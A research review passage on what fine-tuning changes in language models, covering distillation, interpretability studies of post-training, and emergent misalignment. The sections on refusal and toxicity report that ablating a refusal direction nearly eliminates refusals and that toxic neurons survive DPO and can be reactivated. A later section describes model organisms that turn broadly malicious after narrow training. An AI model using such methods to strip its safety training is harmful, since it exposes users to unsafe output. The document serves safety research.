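Comparisons of fine-tuning methods in medicine can mostly test how well a model learns a task, rather than how much medical knowledge it gains. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026) trained Flan-T5-Large, an older model with 783 million weights. LoRA scored 43.52 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, and full fine-tuning scored 40.67. But the facts in a summary come from the text in the prompt, so a model can learn to write one without learning much medicine.

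*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) tried to separate the effect of medical content from that of the language. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10 billion tokens of German medical text and another on the same amount of random German text, less than 1% of which was medical. The random text gave better results in three of eight comparisons, although the medical text produced the larger gains. An adapted model can therefore improve partly because it has had more training in the language.

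The form of the training text matters here, as it does for single facts. In *Learning Beyond the Surface* (2025), LoRA training on original medical and financial documents improved the model only marginally. LoRA training on the same documents, cut down to their essential information, improved it much more.

### Using the original model as a teacher

Distillation offers another way to repair a model after domain training. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. Training then reduces the average of

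$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

over the tokens $y_t$ that the student writes in reply to prompt $x$. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the difference is $\log 10$, or 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, whereas this gives one for every token.

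Thinking Machines tested it on an assistant for its own staff. The team trained Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions, on internal company documents. In some runs they mixed in chat data, made up of the original Qwen3-8B's answers to general prompts. For the repair, they used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on general prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
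|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost instruction following. It also raised the knowledge score by five points, although this stage used no company documents. The model had probably become better at answering questions about what it already knew, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge in the mixed run was a loss of skill in answering.

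No mixture of documents and chat kept instruction following at its original level. Training with LoRA taught the model less from the documents and still caused forgetting. These results come from a private test on one company's documents, so outsiders can't check how hard the knowledge questions were.

The team also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own answers, and every practical learning rate made it worse at following instructions. They suggest that each small batch differs by chance from the model's usual output, so the first updates change the model slightly and the stored answers no longer quite match what it would produce. This qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers reduces forgetting. The answers may have to come from the current version of the model, as they do in on-policy distillation, where the teacher also stays fixed.

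The idea has since spread. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5 deals with the same kind of forgetting between its reinforcement learning stages.

### A role-playing model that lost its tools

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, from September 2026, describes distillation in the opposite direction. A team at Kuaishou's GameMind Lab wanted a small model that could play characters from a novel's fictional world and also call software tools in a game. In training conversations that combined these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters and another model played users, who asked about the fictional world, tried to make the character break role, or prompted it to call tools.

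The team rejected LoRA because the model learned too little about the world with it. They instead used full-parameter training on Qwen3-8B at a learning rate of 0.00001, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct formatting, short replies and little repetition. The report gives no scores, ranks or learning rates for the LoRA trials, so we can't tell from this one team's experience whether a well-tuned adapter would have worked.

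The table gives scores out of 100 at each stage. Both distillation stages belong to a separate line of training that started again from the original Qwen3-8B.

| Stage | Tool use | Knowledge of the world | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 24.83 | 1.90 | 85.14 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 12.53 | 38.10 | 90.92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.55 | 34.29 | 90.61 |
| Distillation, first stage | 24.83 | 9.52 | 90.12 |
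| Distillation, second stage | 24.78 | 32.86 | 92.08 |

Even full training taught the model the answers to only 38% of the questions about the world, and it halved the score for tool use. The score for the simplest function calls fell only from 75.83 to 71.92, but the score for requests that needed several calls at once fell from 93.00 to 0.50. The model also almost stopped recognising when no available tool was suitable. These failures look more like behaviour learned from the role-playing data than a general loss of the ability to use tools.

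The team made the specialised model the teacher and the original Qwen3-8B the student, rather than using the original model as a teacher to correct those habits, as Thinking Machines did. The team describes this as recovering the lost skills, but the student had never lost them. Distillation gave the student the role-playing behaviour without the side effects of the first round of training.

The first stage used the same per-token score as Thinking Machines. It transferred the characters' manner well but very little knowledge, because the teacher could only score tokens that the student generated. For example, if the right answer is a name and the teacher gives it a probability of 90% but the student gives it 0.01%, the student would generate it about once in 10,000 attempts, so training would almost never reinforce it.

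For the second stage, the team used only prompts about the fictional world and compared the student's predictions with the teacher's 64 most probable next tokens:

$$\sum_{v \in \text{top 64}} \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

In the example, the missing name contributes $0.9 \times \log(0.9/0.0001)$, or about 8.2, every time the student reaches that point, even if it never writes the name. Training therefore pushes the student towards the name at once. Thinking Machines probably needed only the simpler score because its student had to recover behaviour it could still produce. The KuaiRP student had to learn names and facts it had no reason to guess.

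The second stage raised the knowledge score from 9.52 to 32.86 without harming tool use. The team also gave less weight to the teacher's predictions once the student's text had drifted from what the teacher would write, and they credit this with improving knowledge. The change raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 17.14 to 20.00, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.86 with or without it.

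The whole procedure brought no similar gains on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which was already much better at staying in character. The team attributes this to outdated training conversations, since the newer general model could already do much of what they were trying to teach.

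## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

After full fine-tuning, the Kuaishou role-playing model failed almost every request that needed several tool calls. We can't tell from its score whether training erased the skill or only stopped the model from using it. To tell the difference, researchers compare a model's internal representations before and after training. In most of the cases they have studied, old facts and features survive, and training changes when the model uses them. This helps explain why a small update can be enough for alignment, though it can still have large effects.

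### How researchers look inside a model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used three common tools. One of them, activation patching, looks for the places where a fact affects the model's answer. The model judges pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers record its internal representation of the true statement at every layer and token. They then give it the false statement, replace a single representation with the recorded one, and measure

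$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means this swap pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Repeating the swap for every layer and token shows where information about the fact passes through the model. It doesn't show which weights store the fact, because an earlier layer may have retrieved it and passed it on.

Another tool finds a direction by comparing two sets of prompts. If $D_+$ contains true statements, $D_-$ contains false ones and $h(s)$ is the internal representation of statement $s$, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

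$$t = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{s \in D_+} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{s \in D_-} h(s)$$

If this direction also separates true from false statements on new subjects, the model's activity contains information about truth, but that doesn't prove the model uses it. The direction may also reflect another difference between the two sets, such as their subject.

To test whether the direction $t$ affects behaviour, researchers can intervene while the model runs, either adding $t$ to its activity or removing the part of the activity that lies along $t$. For example, removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the activity $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is enough to cause it, and if removing the direction stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on it. Even then, the model may have other ways to produce it.

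### Facts and truthfulness

Du and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two later versions of each, one after supervised fine-tuning only and one after all post-training. They made maps for seven sets of statements, about subjects such as cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. In 27 of 28 comparisons, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at between 0.967 and 0.999. The exception was a Mistral model that usually called false statements true in one task, so the swaps could reveal little.

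The maps may be less alike than they look, because the researchers set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether the few strongest places match. Individual places still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment also used easy facts that the base models had probably already learned. Even those taken from the fine-tuning data included the location of the Eiffel Tower. The experiment is good evidence that post-training doesn't move facts a model has already learned, but it doesn't show where a model stores new ones.

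The researchers also swapped representations between models. Those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained model had therefore developed some new representations. These need not contain new knowledge, since an old fact encoded in a new way could also fail in the base model.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the direction for truthfulness. Du and colleagues tested the direction on each of six sets of statements, computing it each time from the other five. In the finished Llama model, the model's own direction separated true from false statements with 82.5% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on the set. The base model's direction achieved 80.9% to 98.9% in the same model and did better on three of the six sets. The two directions were also about equally effective at changing the finished model's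 answers. Their scores never differed by more than 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that the model became certain of the opposite answer.

A model can keep this direction and still write falsehoods. Ghosh and colleagues found more false statements after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. Du and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the fully fine-tuned models still stored many of the facts they got wrong. But Du and colleagues didn't test those models, and judging whether a short statement is true is much easier than writing a long answer without mistakes.

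### Refusal and confidence

Refusal changed more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it on harmful requests to see if refusals stopped, and added it on harmless ones to see if refusals began. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of requests that a post-trained model refused with no intervention, with its own direction, and with its base model's direction.

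| Model | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 1 / 95 | 0 / 100 / 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 / 0 / 87 | 2 / 75 / 9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 85 / 4 / 13 | 3 / 68 / 27 |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect in the post-trained Llama and Gemma models, so post-training seems to have changed what triggers refusal. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Qwen, but removing the base direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%. Another exception was the Llama model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when the direction was added to the base model itself.

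The comparison with truthfulness is also uneven. For truthfulness, the researchers used the same layer and the last token in every version of Llama. For refusal, they used whichever token worked best: the fourth-last in the base model, the second-last after supervised fine-tuning, and the last in the finished model. The models also read the requests in different chat formats. Some of the difference between the refusal directions may therefore come from where and how the researchers measured them.

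Du and colleagues report that the refusal direction transfers better from a finished model to its base model than the reverse, and that it can make the base model refuse. The base model can evidently produce refusals already, and post-training mostly changes what triggers them. This fits the finding by Chen, Perin and colleagues that a new output layer alone made base models refuse openly harmful questions.

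Post-trained models often assign very different probabilities to their answers than base models do. The researchers tested whether changes in entropy neurons explain this difference and rejected that explanation. These neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward layer, can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. The researchers picked the ten clearest examples in each model. In five comparisons across two generations of Llama and one Mistral model, eight to ten of the ten were the same before and after post-training, with almost the same weights.

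That rules out the idea that post-training makes a different set of neurons control confidence. The same neurons could still play a role, because post-training could make them more or less active without changing their output weights. The cause of the change in confidence is still unknown.

### Toxic features that remain after training

If training leaves old features in place, a model that has stopped writing insults may still have the features needed to write them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by using DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small and old language model, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations.

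Their analysis treats each feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. When the layer's input $x$ matches the key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the model's running state, which makes certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose values promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these values from the model's last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

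DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons' keys and values barely changed. The neurons had become less active because small changes in earlier layers had moved $x$ away from their keys. These changes were mostly in the values of neurons that are normally inactive. In GPT-2, such a neuron outputs a slightly negative number instead of zero, so moving its value in one direction pushes $x$ a little in the other. These small pushes add up across thousands of neurons. When the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458, which confirms that the features were still there.

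Later work supports only part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original models to its level after DPO. If lower activity in toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

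The rest came from small changes in activity across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others towards it, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the original models, toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and 85% and 94% as much in Llama and Gemma, respectively. The large effect isn't surprising, since they selected the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity.

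Both studies found that the weights hardly moved. An update spread over every neuron can still be simple to describe, so it doesn't necessarily require full-parameter training. Yang and colleagues also adjusted each neuron's activity by a simple rule based on how its value vector aligned with a single toxicity direction. Without training the model's weights, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the text matched reference passages slightly less well. A low-rank adapter can also make a spread-out change, because it alters nearly every entry of a weight matrix.

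### New behaviour on top of old skills

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of a skill that the model keeps. They tested this on small models whose skills they could control. They pretrained one model to count how often a letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one.

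Models whose pretraining rarely included counting *b* took this shortcut. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, they seemed unable to count *a*, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Models whose pretraining included more counting of *b* learned to count it instead, even when most of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut.

The learning rate affected how much information survived fine-tuning. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the researchers could still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal activity, but at a tenth, the information became harder to recover in models that had learned the shortcut. The wrapper is therefore thin partly because the learning rate was low.

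They also tested models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model pretrained without twists started with them in 12% of its stories and reached 31% after 30 training steps. Two fine-tuned models also started at 12% but reached 44% and 56%. The old skill apparently made relearning faster, but nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories.

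The behaviour that fine-tuning preserves is a safety risk, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when it is done for an unrelated purpose.

Later studies agree more about which skills survive fine-tuning than about where the wrapper is located. Lee and colleagues found changes spread through the layers of GPT-2, while Jain and colleagues found them in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for departing from the original model may spread the changes out, but they didn't test this. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reviews other work in which fine-tuning improved the base model's existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text, and reinforcement learning mostly taught a model when to use its existing ways of reasoning. None of these findings shows what happens when the base model has no relevant skill to build on.

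### Reading the prompt or writing the answer

Fine-tuning can change how a model reads a prompt, how it writes the answer, or both. Loos and Eberle separated these using the model's KV cache. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache. The researchers had a fine-tuned model read a prompt, then gave its cache to the original model, which wrote the answer. If the answer shows the new behaviour, the way the fine-tuned model read the prompt was enough to cause it. They also gave the original model's cache to the fine-tuned model, to test whether it could still produce the behaviour.

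The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on twelve behaviours, mostly with rank-32 LoRA. Four were conventions, such as always answering in German or writing without capital letters. Four were dispositions, such as giving harmful medical advice or agreeing with false claims about geography. The other four were skills, such as extracting records from text in a fixed format.

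Conventions mostly moved with the cache. The original model began answering in German, even though its weights hadn't changed. Dispositions also moved substantially, especially when the researchers kept swapping the cache during the answer. Skills usually didn't move, though the ability to convert Georgian and Hungarian spelling to pronunciation partly did. In the reverse test, most conventions and dispositions disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original cache, while skills suffered much less. The main exceptions were the two tasks with structured output, which also got worse when the swap continued through the answer.

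Much of the change came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat format, which were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for conventions and dispositions, LoRA may act like an instruction written into the model's representation of the prompt. This fits the view that alignment selects behaviour the model already has, and a written instruction could achieve results similar to fine-tuning for the conventions. The skills fit the opposing view better, because the model needed its new weights while writing. But researchers have trained caches that carry skills, so this result applies only to what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache.

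The comparison with full-parameter training again depended on the learning rate. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German with LoRA and with full-parameter training, then gave each trained model the original model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the LoRA model stopped answering in German, while the full-parameter model still did about 61% of the time. Full-parameter training seems to build the habit deeper into the model at that rate, but the LoRA model reached 64% at a rate of 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. When the researchers multiplied the full-parameter learning rates by 7.7, the curves for the two methods nearly matched.

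That factor is close to the ratio of about ten that Thinking Machines found between the best learning rates for the two methods. It didn't depend on full training's access to more of the model, since training only the matrices that LoRA adapts, without the limit on rank, gave nearly the same curve. At a learning rate of 0.00001, rank made no difference to LoRA. At 0.00005, the share of German answers with the original cache was 10–17% for ranks up to 8 and 65% for rank 512. Loos and Eberle used a version of LoRA that divides the update by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, so higher ranks may also have taken larger steps.

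The match wasn't complete at the highest learning rate for full training, 0.00003. The trained model nearly always answered in German, but its cache made the original model do so only 21% of the time. LoRA's cache still worked in at least 78% of cases at every rate up to 0.0002, which is close to LoRA's equivalent of 0.00003. The factor of 7.7 also comes from one behaviour in one model. For other behaviours, the researchers compared the two methods only at the same learning rate, 0.00001, and the results clearly depended on the type of behaviour. Record extraction didn't transfer through the cache with either method. Fully trained models still followed their conventions when given the original model's cache, as LoRA models do at higher rates.

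### Narrow training with broad effects

A change to one part of a model's behaviour can spread to others. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful answers about one subject also starts to behave badly on others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made simple versions of this effect for researchers to study. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, their set-up has five datasets that can cause it, the strongest of which contains risky financial advice. One version of the set-up uses only a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

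A rank-1 adapter can change a layer's output along only one direction. Every later layer receives that change whatever the prompt is about, so it can affect behaviour on many subjects.

The adapter also has a large scaling factor, despite having few weights. *An Emergent Mirage* uses the same rank-1 design on Qwen2.5-14B with $\alpha$ set to 256, and compares it with rank-32 adapters throughout the model that have an $\alpha$ of 64. LoRA usually multiplies the product of its two matrices by $\alpha$ divided by the rank, which is 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapters.

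Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied how models represent this behaviour internally in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Loos and Eberle cite it, with other work, as evidence that a few directions related to a persona control the behaviour. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character. Bad medical advice is more typical of a careless or malicious person than of a helpful one, so training on it makes that kind of character more likely, which also affects the model's answers on other topics.

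The effect can be broad but infrequent. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice, and an AI judge rated 7.2% of the LoRA version's answers malicious, compared with none of the original model's. The rate for their fully trained models was 5% to 8%, so training every weight neither prevented the problem nor made it much worse. When the fine-tuned models used the original model's cache, the rate fell to 2% or less after full training and to zero after LoRA. The spread therefore seems to depend largely on how the fine-tuned model processes the prompt.

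Narrow training also changes a model's internal activity on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six were Turner and colleagues' misaligned models. The rest had learned either to prefer cats or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activity across the texts.

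The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it corresponded to words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference back to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk and earning big with high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details.

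Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject. As evidence, they found that removing the constant difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data largely removed the traces, though in some cases it also made it harder for the model to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

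These results are a reason to be careful with much of the evidence on fine-tuning. Many experiments teach a model one convention or a few false facts because the outcome is easy to measure, and the resulting models may have a constant bias that models trained on varied conversations lack. Slocum and colleagues found that some implanted facts resemble genuine knowledge inside the model, but the training that implants them can still leave an obvious trace.

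### Four meanings of a small change

When people call a fine-tuning update small, they may mean that it changes the weights little, uses little data, alters the model's mechanisms only superficially, or has a narrow effect. An update can have any of these properties without the others.

A change to a model's weights can be small because few weights were free to change or because the weights moved only a short distance. Training GPT-2 against toxicity changed every layer but moved each weight very little. The rank-1 adapter for harmful advice had few trained weights but a very high scale.

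LIMA's update was small in data, with only 1,000 training examples, but every weight could change. The implanted facts were learned from a large collection of synthetic documents, and training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

A change is shallow in mechanism if the model keeps its old abilities and only uses them differently. Shallow changes can be spread widely through the model. The change that reduced toxicity, for example, was spread over all the feed-forward neurons and left the toxic features intact. Depth also depends on how the model was trained. With the same adapter and examples, a higher learning rate made the model's tendency to answer in German less dependent on how it had read the prompt.

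An update is narrow in effect if it changes only the behaviour the developer meant to change. Emergent misalignment shows that training a small number of weights on a single subject can still change behaviour far beyond that subject. A developer can count the trained weights and examples in advance, but has to test the model on subjects outside the training data to see how far the effects have spread.
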